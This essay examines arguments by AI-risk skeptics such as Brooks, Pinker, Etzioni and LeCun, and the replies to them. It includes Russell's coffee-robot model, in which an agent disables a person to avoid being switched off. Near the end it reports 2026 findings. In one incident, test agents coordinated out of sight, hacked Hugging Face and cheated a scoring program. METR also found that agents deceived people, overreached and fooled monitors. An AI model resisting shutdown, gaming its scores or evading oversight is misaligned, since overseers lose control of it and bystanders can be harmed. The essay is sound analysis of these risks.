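Brooks did address indifferent machines in September 2017. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, Brooks (2017) challenged forecasts of mass job losses, human-level AI, runaway self-improvement, machines with misaligned goals and machines that hate people. MIT Technology Review published a shorter version the next month as *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*.

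Brooks accepted that programs can have badly chosen goals. For example, after he bought an airline ticket, websites kept showing him ads for tickets to the same city. But he denied that anyone could ever build a program that was clever enough to subvert human society to make paperclips and yet didn't understand the trouble it was causing. He called the idea "just plain dumb". This is a good objection to the idea of a brilliant machine that doesn't understand the harm it causes, but Bostrom's machine could understand the harm and still have no reason to avoid it.

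Brooks also thought it was hopeless to try to prove mathematically that an AI system shares human goals, since large teams could not prove even a 1,000-line program safe from hackers. He added that people had lived with horses for thousands of years and "had not a single theorem about horses". Few people who have tried to verify software would dispute his point about programs. The comparison with horses is less helpful, because horses are stronger than people but not smarter, and the dispute was about machines that are smarter.

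The seven errors are as follows.

1. Over- and underestimating: people expect too much of a technology soon and too little of it later.
2. Imagining magic: nobody knows the limits of a technology that is far enough ahead, so people credit it with unlimited power. Isaac Newton, handed an iPhone, might have wondered whether it could turn lead into gold, and might not have guessed that it needed charging.
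3. Performance versus competence: people see a machine do one task and assume that it has the wider abilities of a person who can do that task.
4. Suitcase words: a word such as "learn" has many meanings packed into it (the term is Marvin Minsky's), and people hear all of them when a machine has achieved only one.
5. Exponentials: people assume that a run of rapid doubling will continue.
6. Hollywood scenarios: films add one new machine to a world that is otherwise unchanged. Brooks expected merely annoying machines to come long before murderous ones, so that people would have time to adapt.
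7. Speed of deployment: people expect the physical world to change as fast as a website. New factories still used controllers designed in 1968 to imitate electrical relays.

The first error is to overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run, a tendency usually called Amara's law after the futurist Roy Amara. Brooks illustrated it with GPS. The US military began launching the satellites in 1978 to aim bombs, nearly cancelled the programme several times, and first used it in war in 1991. By 2017 GPS was helping to synchronise the American electricity grid and could show Brooks which side of the street he had run along. He thought people had overestimated AI in the 1960s and 1980s and were doing so again, but that they were probably underestimating it in the long run.

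Amara's law does not specify when the short run ends. Brooks conceded this ("The question is how long is the long term") and offered the other six errors as reasons to think it is very long. One reader commented under the essay that exponential growth also starts slowly and then surprises people, so the first error is hard to reconcile with the fifth.

The most useful idea in the essay is the third error, which is to infer a machine's competence from its performance as we would a person's. If a stranger tells you that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, you can assume that the stranger also knows what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far a person can throw one, and whether a three-month-old baby can play. With people, that inference nearly always works. An image-labelling program of 2017 could produce the same caption but could not answer any of those questions. It had no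 knowledge of what a person was, or that parks are usually outdoors.

The distinction also limits what one can infer from failure. If success at a task does not show that a machine has a person's general abilities, then failure at something people find easy does not show that it will fail at something they find hard. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 without any understanding that it was playing a game. Judging whether a machine is dangerous requires knowing how well it can perform the dangerous task, and Brooks's distinction does not settle that.

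On exponentials, Brooks began with Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip kept doubling at a regular interval. He gave three ways in which such a trend can fail: it reaches a physical limit, customers stop wanting more, or it was never exponential in the first place. His example of the second was the iPod. The storage that $400 would buy went from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007, doubling every year. Ten more years of this would have given 160,000 gigabytes, but the best iPhone of 2017 had 256, because a few hundred gigabytes hold more music than most people own. (The magazine version has different dates, with 10 gigabytes in 2002 and no entry for 2005, so the doubling was less regular than he had remembered. It still stopped.)

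Brooks put AI under the third heading because deep learning had taken thirty years to succeed and was "an isolated event", and there was no law for how often such events would happen. This was a reasonable reading in 2017. Three years later, researchers at OpenAI reported that a language model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly and predictably as its developers increase the model's size, the amount of data and the computing power. That is closer to a law than anything Brooks thought AI had. But it predicts the error rate, not which abilities will appear, and it helps only as long as somebody pays for the next increase, so his second way of failing could still apply.

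Another reader objected that similar reasoning would justify dismissing the threat of global warming. Brooks answered that data had long supported global warming, whereas there was "no evidence at all" that superintelligent machines were possible, and that people who act on every imaginable disaster end up frozen by fear. He was right to ask for evidence, but nobody can have direct evidence about a machine before someone builds it, and requiring it would rule out preparing for any new technology in advance. Brooks himself quoted Arthur C. Clarke's law that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong, and admitted that he should perhaps be wary of it.

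### His answer to Musk on regulation

In July 2017 Musk told a meeting of US state governors that AI was "the biggest risk that we face as a civilization" and that government should regulate it before it was too late. Two days later Brooks replied at an event at MIT. Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation* quotes him as saying, "Let's talk about regulation of the self-driving system on his Teslas." He added that Musk and others who gave such warnings did not work in AI, while those who did knew "how hard it is to get anything to work at product level". He was right that Musk and Hawking did not work in AI, but Russell did.

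Brooks made his better point in a TechCrunch interview, partly reprinted in the blog post *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again* (2017). He asked what behaviour Musk wanted a regulation to change. A rule has to forbid or require something, and in 2017 nobody could say which line of research would lead to a dangerous superintelligence. By contrast, regulators could write rules for Teslas, which were already on the road. The objection has less force against Bostrom and the signatories of the 2015 open letter, who were asking for research.

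Brooks was also more careful about dates by then. In *Domo Arigato Mr. Roboto*, an earlier essay in the same series, he wrote that "the next few decades" would bring no AI, benevolent or malevolent, with any internal understanding of those terms. He did not object to research on the question, only to people expecting results soon and proposing regulations for "imagined pitfalls". A claim about the next few decades is much easier to defend than one about "a few hundred years", but it makes a weaker case for ignoring the problem.

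### The scorecard

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and spaceflight, and promised to score them every year until 2050, when he will be 95. Few people on either side of the argument have made predictions that are so easy to check. In his eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that the predictions had "held up pretty well" and that overall he had been a little too optimistic. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he scored seven more before their dates, which left 19 open.

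| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's verdict by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Came in 2023, with large language models |
| A conversational agent that keeps long-term context and does not fall into patterns | Lab demonstration no earlier than 2023, in use in 2025 | Half achieved; he had been too optimistic |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Lab demonstration no earlier than 2026, product no earlier than 2030 | No lab demonstration |
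| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | No earlier than 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one kind |
| Dexterous robot hands, generally available | 2030 to 2040 | Very slow progress |
| AI with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse | No earlier than 2030 | Open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Open |
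| A robot that understands people as a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 | Open |

*Selected predictions on robotics and AI.*

Brooks's robotics predictions were good. Many people thought he was very pessimistic in 2018, but robots have arrived even more slowly than he expected. However, most of his predictions have the form "no earlier than", so they count as correct if nothing happens before the stated date. A prediction of "no earlier than 2028" would be correct whether the technology arrived in 2030 or 2300. None of the predictions mentions malevolent AI or superintelligence, and the 2014 essay's prediction about lizard-level AI runs until 2044.

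Brooks also grades his own predictions, and some of the grades are debatable. He counts large language models as the big thing "beyond deep learning" that he predicted, although he explains in the same review that they use the same kind of network with many more layers. He admits he had "no idea it would be LLMs". In 2018 he predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up points before 2032. Passengers in several cities can already hail a Waymo, the robot taxi from Google's parent company. Brooks has a special category, "hemming and hawing", for achievements that look like what he predicted but fall short of what companies had promised, and he gives Waymo as an example because remote staff help the cars out of difficulties. A power failure across much of San Francisco on 20 December 2025 supports his point. Waymos stopped at dark traffic lights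 and sent requests for human confirmation, the requests piled up, and the waiting cars blocked junctions. Still, passengers who already ride without a driver might think his prediction was wrong.

### Fast progress with language, slow progress with hands

Brooks left some of the tests in his 2017 essay off his scorecard. He wrote that no program could understand one page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. AI assistants now write, test and repair much longer programs, and in January 2026 Brooks credited them with "real progress", though in what he called a narrow field. Models that accept images can also answer his questions about the Frisbee.

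He had also written that research on human-level AI was stuck on the same problems of reasoning and common sense as fifty years earlier. One measure of this was the Winograd schema, a sentence with a pronoun that a reader can resolve only by knowing something about the world. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the reader has to work out whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase. In a 2016 contest with such pronoun problems, the best program got 58% right. By 2019, a language model got about 90% right on the standard set of schemas.

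Brooks's distinction between performance and competence explains why programs passing the Winograd test did not end the argument. Many researchers concluded that a program could pass without having common sense, and looked for harder tests. When Brooks first used ChatGPT, he asked it how to adapt an old program of his to Apple's new chips. It gave him detailed instructions, but the system functions it told him to call did not exist, though their names were plausible. He wrote that a language model learns which word is likely to come next, and so produces something that sounds like an answer. He expects the useful work of the next decade to be building mechanisms that constrain such models. His distinction has held up better than his examples. Programs still fail in ways that no person with the same skills would, but they perform a far wider range of tasks than he foresaw.

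Progress in robotics has challenged Brooks's view much less. He reported in January 2026 that suction grippers had become much better at picking objects from a jumbled pile, but that hands with fingers had improved very slowly and machine learning had not sped this up. Humanoid robots could dance on a hard floor after practising for that particular floor. They could not get up after a fall, ran for only minutes on a battery, and were unsafe to stand near when they walked. The companies planning to put them in homes intended to have people operate them remotely. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot says Elon*, reported that Brooks called Musk's vision of humanoid assistants "pure fantasy thinking". By mid-2026 iRobot had put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, and Brooks had still not seen anyone demonstrate one that could cope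 with the steps and clutter of an ordinary house.

The abilities that Brooks listed in 2014 have not arrived together. Training on text gave language models many skills at once, including a broad working knowledge of how people talk and behave, all without a body. The reassuring version of the arithmetic fails in this case because a single advance partly met several requirements. It did not fully meet any of them, and Brooks would deny that it supplied understanding. But the slow progress of robot hands is now weak evidence of how dangerous a system that acts through computers might be, even if it helps predict when a robot will be able to help someone out of bed.

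Brooks's view has changed little. In an interview quoted in the blog post *Best thing I read this week* (2025), he said that human-level AI "could be 300 years away because we're dealing in the wrong kind of stuff". He compared the field to Newton's alchemy, which was bound to fail because turning lead into gold takes nuclear physics and nobody then knew that atoms had a nucleus. If AI needs a discovery of that kind, nobody can say how long it will take, so he was right to say "could be". In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks estimates that a new research idea usually takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. At that rate, 300 years would be enough for 15 to 30 such ideas, one after another. The network design behind today's language models went from publication in 2017 to "next big thing" on his scorecard in six years, although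 the neural networks it builds on had taken decades.

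## Why would an intelligent machine want to harm anyone?

Ng and Brooks argued mainly about how soon human-level AI would arrive. Another common argument was that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, so even a very intelligent machine would have no reason to turn on people. This argument would apply however soon human-level AI arrived. Oren Etzioni, Steven Pinker and Yann LeCun each made a version of it between 2014 and 2017, and Brooks's point about volition is closely related. The versions rest on different premises, some much better than others.

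### Etzioni: intelligence is not autonomy

Etzioni's essay of December 2014 was a reply to Musk and Hawking. In the extracts printed in the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he wrote that the popular dystopian picture of AI is wrong because "it equates intelligence with autonomy". An AI that starts doing what it wants, he thought, is as unlikely as a calculator that starts making its own calculations. A longer extract in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* attributes to the worriers the assumption that a smart computer "will create its own goals, and have its own will". His argument can be set out in four steps:

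1. An AI could turn on people only if it had goals of its own.
2. Having goals of one's own is a matter of autonomy, and intelligence does not bring autonomy with it.
3. People decide how much autonomy a machine gets.
4. So making AI more intelligent does not, by itself, make it a threat.

He defended the second and third steps at more length in a lecture. *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?* (Etzioni, 2017) divides the possibilities into a two-by-two table of intelligence and autonomy. Its example of high autonomy and low intelligence is teenagers drinking on a Saturday night. AlphaGo has high intelligence and low autonomy, since it cannot even decide to play a different game. Computer viruses are not intelligent, but they are dangerous because they copy themselves from machine to machine. Etzioni also feared autonomy in weapons, and thought that intelligence might prevent some of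 the mistakes that kill civilians.

The second step is right, and AlphaGo is good evidence for it. The first is doubtful because, as MIRI told Brooks, a machine can do as much damage with a goal someone gives it as with one it invents.

The third step has become less convincing. The Marginal Revolution post argued in May 2015 that customers would not want a self-driving car with its own opinions, one that might ask for a raise. That is probably still true, but customers do want systems that work for hours without supervision, and AI companies now sell them as "agents". Etzioni himself, in his account of viruses and weapons, attributed the danger to autonomy.

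### Pinker: being smart is not wanting something

Pinker (2015) made his version of the argument in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, published on the website Edge in January 2015. He defined intelligence as "the ability to deploy novel means to attain a goal" and argued that the goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself". He attributed the human taste for conquest to natural selection in one species of primate. He concluded that a superhumanly intelligent machine need not want to depose its masters. He also found it telling that few people predicting disaster imagined AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate.

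Pinker's conclusion follows from his premises, but the first premise restates Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that goals are independent of intelligence. If that is true, neither a wish to dominate nor concern for people comes with intelligence. Pinker drew only the first of these conclusions, the reassuring one.

Pinker did consider a machine that pursues one of its goals, such as getting energy, at the expense of others, such as human safety. He answered that engineers would build in safeguards with the same common sense they apply to table saws and space heaters, and that slow progress would leave "plenty of time for feedback from incremental implementations". *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (Torres, 2017) quotes an AI safety researcher who wished someone would tell Pinker to read anything on the subject other than a news story. That is a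 little unfair, since Pinker addressed misaligned goals, though briefly. His answer depends on engineers having the time and skill to correct their mistakes, not on the machine's motives.

A person who wants to dominate others could build a machine to help, so human malice needs a separate answer. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, considers this the strongest argument against the sceptics. Pinker's answer to it was that an evil genius would need a brilliant mind, a perfectly loyal and secret team, and a run of good luck, and that these small probabilities multiply. The probabilities do multiply, but capable AI would raise some of them because it could do much of the team's work.

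### LeCun: nobody has to build in the drive to dominate

LeCun told the journalist who wrote *Inside the Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2016) that much bad human behaviour comes from basic drives to survive, to reproduce and to avoid pain. He saw no reason to expect a self-preservation instinct in robots "unless we build it into them". In a question-and-answer session on the website Quora, probably in mid-2016, he called the will to dominate "a very human one (and only for certain humans)", as City AM's *Phew! Facebook's AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat* reported. His reasoning was roughly this:

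- People harm and dominate one another because evolution gave them drives that lead to it.
- Machines did not evolve, so they will have such drives only if their builders put them in.
- Competent builders will leave the drives out and put safeguards in.
- Intelligent machines will therefore have no reason to threaten humanity.

LeCun later supported the first premise with the example of orangutans, telling TIME that they are smart but not social, and have no desire to dominate anybody. The example shows that an animal can be intelligent without caring about rank. It doesn't show that an intelligent animal can lack a drive for self-preservation, since an orangutan will still try hard not to be killed.

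His third premise is about engineers. In a February 2016 Facebook post, he wrote that a robot takeover would require "many stupid engineering mistakes", like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine and no brakes. He added, half in jest, that if anyone built a malevolent general AI, someone else could build a narrow AI whose only purpose was to destroy it. Luke Muehlhauser, who had previously run MIRI, objected in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016) that he knew of nobody who was worried about malevolent AI.

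### Harm without ill will

Muehlhauser had already given the standard reply in December 2014, in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. The harm would be a side effect of the machine pursuing a goal, as with Bostrom's paperclip machine. Torres compares it to the way people kill ants when they build a suburb, even though they don't hate them.

Michael Shermer, quoting the science writer Michael Chorost, had objected that an AI without feelings could not want to do anything. Torres answered with the example of a bulldozer whose throttle someone has wedged open with a shoe, and with the researcher Olle Häggström's question of whether a heat-seeking missile needs emotions to hit its target. These examples are enough to refute the claim about feelings, but people can stop a runaway bulldozer, and the examples do not show that a machine without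 feelings could outwit anyone.

Muehlhauser quotes Stuart Russell's mathematical version of the reasoning. When a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and one of those may be something that people care about. Torres's example is a self-driving car told only to reach the airport as quickly as possible. Its objective includes only time, so the car would accept any amount of passenger nausea and any number of pedestrian deaths to save a second.

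In 2016 Dafoe and Russell complained that Etzioni was not even addressing the reasoning that had made Bostrom's book influential. In his lecture a year later, Etzioni illustrated part of that reasoning himself. He imagined telling an assistant on his laptop to reduce his hard drive use. It reports that it has finished, having deleted a dataset that took him years to assemble and every copy of a funding proposal. "It was obeying my command," he said. The assistant does harm without a will of its own, so the story is a counterexample to the first step of his 2014 argument.

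Etzioni blamed a lack of common sense. A more intelligent assistant would know that he wanted to keep his data, but that knowledge would help only if the assistant's goal gave it a reason to act on it. Etzioni also proposed that every AI system should have an "impregnable" off switch. Instrumental convergence is about whether a machine with a goal would leave such a switch alone.

### A robot that fetches coffee

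LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador restated the argument about evolution in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun 2019), published in Scientific American in September 2019. According to its subtitle, the impulse to dominate comes from a survival instinct that AI never had to evolve. Parlons Futur's *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio* preserves the public argument that followed, which contains the clearest exchange between the two sides on motives.

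Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that would disable that person. He modeled this as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of an agent that makes a series of choices with partly random results. The best policy, he wrote, always includes pressing the button, even though the robot has no hatred or survival instinct.

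Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1 point and p is the chance that the person switches the robot off first. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected score is 1 − p. If it presses the button, it can't be switched off and gets 1 point for certain, so pressing is better whenever p is above zero. The robot gets no points for staying on, so it prevents the shutdown only because it cannot fetch coffee when it is off.

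Zador and LeCun objected that a real robot would face other considerations. Zador pointed out that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. LeCun said that designers would add "safeguard terms" to the objective to penalize harmful actions. He also said that once the robot had brought the coffee, it would have no further reason to stay switched on. The table gives an invented example of each consideration, with p = 1%.

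| Robot's situation | Points expected if it leaves the person alone | Points expected if it presses the button | Better choice for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coffee, pressing costs nothing | 0.99 | 1 | Press |
| One coffee, 20% chance that others stop the robot for pressing | 0.99 | 0.80 | Leave alone |
| One coffee, safeguard takes away 10 points for pressing | 0.99 | −9 | Leave alone |
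| A coffee every day for ten years, same safeguard | 3,613.5 | 3,640 | Press |

*Illustrative values. In the last row the only risk is a permanent switch-off on the first morning.*

The objections work in the second and third rows. In the fourth, the same safeguard fails because the robot has far more to lose. A 1% chance of missing 3,650 coffees lowers its expected score by 36.5 points, which is more than the penalty. Designers could raise the penalty, but they would have to keep it above whatever the robot stood to gain. The penalty also covers only the button. If nobody had thought to penalise locking the kitchen door, the robot would lock it to keep the person away. Amodei and colleagues had described this problem of side effects in 2016.

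LeCun's point about finished tasks is a good one, and it suggests giving machines limited jobs. It is less reassuring when the goal is to make as much money as possible on the stock market, an example another participant in the debate had raised, because that job is never finished.

Russell wanted to change the objective in a different way, by making the machine unsure of what people want. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 90% chance that its errand is worth 1 point and a 10% chance that it is harmful and worth −5. Suppose also the person will switch it off only if the errand is harmful. The robot can expect 0.9 points if it leaves the switch alone and 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 if it disables the person, so it now does better by allowing people to correct it. This depends on the robot staying in doubt and on the person judging well. If the robot became certain that the errand was good, it would again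 gain from preventing a mistaken switch-off.

### What the reply leaves standing

Russell's coffee robot refutes LeCun's second premise as a general claim, because it shows that a system can have a reason to preserve itself even if nobody built in a survival instinct. The example doesn't show that real systems will behave this way, since Russell stipulated both the button and an agent that finds the best possible policy for a single fixed reward. When Zador said that killing people would rarely be the best solution in practice, Russell answered that it was the best solution in the problem as he had defined it, which was true but didn't address Zador's point. A later reviewer on the Alignment Forum, in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, often agreed with Russell and Bengio, thought that LeCun and Zador sometimes made good points, and found that "confusion hangs thick in the air".

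How closely real systems resemble Russell's agent is an empirical question. Developers reward a language model for some behaviour during training and hope the resulting habits carry over to new situations. They do not give it a formula to maximise while it works. The model may end up with several competing aims, or with habits that amount to no consistent aim. That makes it less likely to pursue one goal regardless of the consequences, but it also makes its aims harder to know in advance.

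In 2014, after setting out the argument from misaligned goals, Muehlhauser acknowledged that "these points alone don't establish" a serious existential threat. He wrote that the technical problems might look easier after a few more decades of research, or the world might cooperate as it had to protect the ozone layer. Torres went further and claimed that getting a machine's values 90% right might be no better than dialling nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly. The comparison assumes, without showing, that a small error in values would be as serious as a wrong digit. That may be true of some goals, but others are more like recipes, where a small error makes the result only slightly worse.

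The sceptics' better argument was that people could correct a bad goal after noticing it. LeCun made this argument whenever someone pressed him on misaligned goals. In Axios' April 2017 interview *Facebook's Yann LeCun*, the interviewer imagined a hedge-fund program that maximises its returns by buying food and then destroying the rest of the world's supply. LeCun replied that society has "checks and balances" to stop evil from gaining infinite power, and that learning to build reliable AI would take time, as it had with aircraft. He did not argue that the program would lack the will to destroy the food.

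In 2019 Yann LeCun gave a fuller account of how correction might work. He argued that people shape children by teaching them and companies by passing laws, and that machines should be easier to correct because their makers can change their objectives directly. He cited Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks several years before and had more recently stopped using the time people spend in the app as a criterion. Russell thought the example proved his own point, because Facebook had changed its objective only after running a very powerful system on the wrong one. The case supports both men, since Facebook did install a bad objective and later replaced it.

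LeCun also repeated, this time seriously, that a specialised machine could always disable a dangerous general one with the same computing power, much as a virus can kill a far more intelligent person. But viruses do not reliably kill the people they infect, and someone would have to build the defending machine in time and give it the right goal. Bengio thought Russell might be worried that such defenders would be armed and could also be misaligned. LeCun compared them to a police force with authority only over machines.

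Bengio summarized the disagreement by saying that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. If failure meant extinction, the remaining 0.1% would correspond to about eight million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. On this reading, the two sides could agree about motives and most of the engineering but still disagree about how much effort to spend on the last 0.1%. Bengio thought it reasonable to expect that people would learn to handle misaligned goals, but he did not think this was certain.

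### What AI agents did in 2026

Researchers can now observe how AI agents behave. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, reported in its *June 2026 progress report* that agents given hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete them or appear to complete them. It put little weight on demonstrations that researchers had staged to provoke bad behaviour. But METR said it knew of no agents, outside artificial scenarios, taking egregious actions "to gain long-term power".

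The first finding is strong evidence that systems can pursue something their makers did not intend. The second is weak evidence against the most alarming part of the convergence thesis. An agent whose task ends within a day has little use for long-term power, just as the robot in the table has less reason to protect itself when it has only one coffee to fetch.

A much more serious case came the next month, when agents that OpenAI was testing on their ability to find and exploit security flaws broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR published an investigation on 26 August. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board that nobody had authorised, and about 700 took part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026),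 one of the three investigators, wrote in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had found a general way to cheat on the test. They then worked together for days to get the scoring program to accept cheated answers.

Accounts of the motive differ slightly. OpenAI's own report described an attempt to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's investigators thought the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scoring program worked. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a better score. The evidence about motive should be treated with some caution, because it comes largely from records of what the agents wrote as they worked, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

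The incident closely fits the reply to Pinker and LeCun. The agents had a goal, Hugging Face's computers were useful for reaching it, and the company's interests were not part of the score. This explanation does not require the agents to have hated Hugging Face or wanted to rule anyone. The incident also shows that many copies of a system can cooperate on a plan that no person approved.

This is still a long way from catastrophe. The agents were already in a test of hacking, so attacking computers was close to their assigned task. Trying to satisfy a scoring program is also very different from trying to survive or gain lasting power. Not all of the agents behaved like single-minded maximisers, either. Roughly 500 of the 1,200 did not join the attack, though this alone does not show that they objected to it. At least one did object. A passage that a reader quotes under the LessWrong copy of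 the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, describes an agent that declined to take part and called another agent's actions "malicious". Training had evidently given some agents a limit that they kept to, which is the sort of safeguard LeCun expected designers to provide, but it was not enough to stop hundreds of others from joining the attack.

METR's June report is also relevant to his idea of machines that police other machines. Companies already run systems that monitor their agents. METR found that these systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but that their quality varied and that agents could disable or fool them.

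### LeCun in 2026

LeCun has left Meta (formerly Facebook) and founded AMI Labs, but his view of the danger has not changed. In an interview published on 1 October, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he said that the recent incidents were "totally preventable" and that the agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained the agents.

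At Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September, he also called today's language models very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). He proposes AI that learns an internal model of the physical world and predicts how it will change. His argument is about when and how human-like intelligence could be built, and it would give no reassurance about the motives of the more capable systems he hopes his own approach will produce. He has relied on design for that reassurance, writing in an earlier post reported by Futurism that AI assistants would have "hardwired drives to submit and not dominate".

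LeCun's account of the Hugging Face attack is hard to reconcile with his earlier confidence in designers. If the agents did exactly what OpenAI asked, a leading company gave a powerful system an objective that left out something important, the mistake Russell had warned about. In 2019 LeCun said that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. In 2026 he said that many AI laboratories lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. These two views are consistent, because the attack involved no superintelligence and better engineering might well have prevented it. But his argument against worrying always depended on competent builders, and he now doubts the competence of several of the companies building the most capable systems.

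LeCun said in 2019 that there would be mistakes, as with any new technology, and recalled that early jetliners lost wings. Aircraft became safer partly because independent investigators could study each crash and publish what they found. After the Hugging Face attack, METR asked companies for a similar process in which they would log such incidents and, ideally, let outside researchers investigate the worst of them, including the "motives" behind the behaviour and how training had produced them. METR's own investigators had six days at OpenAI. A LessWrong reader complained that the company had set "extremely restrictive terms for access" and wanted investigators to have the same freedom as the agency that examines American air crashes.

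## Could AI improve itself faster than people could respond?

Pinker and LeCun expected engineers to notice and correct mistakes in AI systems, but an intelligence explosion might leave no time to do so. If AI went from human-level ability to far beyond it within weeks, people might have only one chance to give it the right goal. The warnings relied heavily on the idea of an intelligence explosion for this reason. Hawking thought that full AI "would take off on its own", and Bostrom had written in 2002 that the period in which machines and people were roughly matched "will likely be brief". Walsh (2016) quotes both remarks in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* before arguing against them.

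I. J. Good thought that once machines could design better machines, there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". His conclusion needs a further premise, because each machine could design a better one even if the improvements shrank with each generation or took longer and longer to find. The main objections of 2015 to 2017 concern this missing premise.

### Dietterich's four steps

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University who also wrote a joint article on AI risk with Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, objected to the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction. It made AI sound like a substance, "Smartonium", that blows up when enough of it is in one place. Connecting AI algorithms to each other would do nothing of the kind, argued Dietterich (2015), in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*. Someone would have to build a system that repeats four steps:

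1. It runs experiments on the world. Outside mathematics and parts of physics, reasoning alone rarely produces new knowledge.
2. It discovers new simplifying structures. The cost of solving most interesting problems grows exponentially with their size, and a better algorithm usually exploits some structure that avoids this.
3. It designs and builds new algorithms and computing devices that use those discoveries.
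4. It gives the new systems autonomy and resources, so that they can repeat the steps and produce more powerful offspring.

Dietterich thought that machines could already do some of what an intelligence explosion would require. Automated scientists existed, programs had designed algorithms, and few computer scientists would claim that the useful shortcuts had run out. He knew of no system that had given autonomy and resources to the new systems it designed, and he thought that only this step was dangerous. He expected most of the new systems to fail, but he could not rule out an explosion if there were enough attempts. He proposed limiting the resources that an automated designer can pass on, which he called easy in practice because engineers do it every day when they test new devices.

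The essay is more a safety proposal than a dismissal. Dietterich was right that an intelligence explosion needs a particular kind of system, but Good also wrote about machines that design machines. Dietterich's point therefore corrects the popular image of an explosion more than it corrects Good's original argument.

### Walsh's six arguments

Walsh, the Sydney professor who had signed the 2015 open letter, presented his paper at an AI conference in February 2016. He expected AI to exceed human ability in 30 or 40 years and denied only that its intelligence would then grow exponentially. He gave six reasons:

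- Speed is not intelligence. A dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess.
- Human ability is one point on a range that runs from the cockroach upwards, and nothing marks it as the point where growth should run away.
- Skill at a task differs from skill at improving how one learns. Deep learning had become much better at recognising speech, but people had made all the improvements to deep learning itself.
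- Returns diminish. AI researchers tend to find the easy gains first and then get stuck.
- Intelligence may have limits, as speed does in physics.
- Some problems become harder so quickly that even exponential improvement in computers cannot keep up.

Walsh considered the argument about learning to learn one of the strongest. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) replied that he had published similar arguments a year before Walsh, had weighed them against the evidence for an intelligence explosion, and leaned towards expecting one. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), a survey of the field, draws on work by Kaj Sotala to answer the dog argument. It suggests that better mental representations could improve the quality of a machine's thinking as well as its speed. The dog argument also applies only to a system that cannot do the job at any speed, whereas a competent programmer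 who thought a thousand times faster would write many more programs.

### What happens when returns diminish?

To make the argument about returns easier to judge, suppose a system starts at 100 points on some measure of ability. Its first round of self-improvement adds 10 points, and each later round adds r times as much as the round before. After n rounds it has gained 10 × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) points.

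| Rounds completed | r = 0.8 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 145 | 200 | 360 |
| 20 | 149 | 300 | 1,967 |
| 50 | 150 | 600 | about 455,000 |

*Illustrative level of ability, starting from 100.*

With r = 0.8, the system never passes 150. With r = 1.0, it gains 10 points every round, and with r = 1.2, each gain is larger than the last. All three systems improve themselves repeatedly, so showing that AI can improve AI does not settle the dispute. The result depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find, and on whether something else the work needs runs short. In Walsh's example, where r = 0.5, the first gain is half the starting level and each later gain is half the one before, so the system never more than doubles its ability.

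By the same arithmetic, diminishing returns can still add up to a large improvement. When r is below 1, each gain is smaller than the last, and the total gain is the first gain divided by 1 − r. A first gain of 10 points leads to a total gain of 50 points if r = 0.8, but 1,000 points if r = 0.99, which would leave the system at eleven times its starting level. Walsh himself saw no reason to think that human intelligence is close to the limit, or that the limit is far beyond it.

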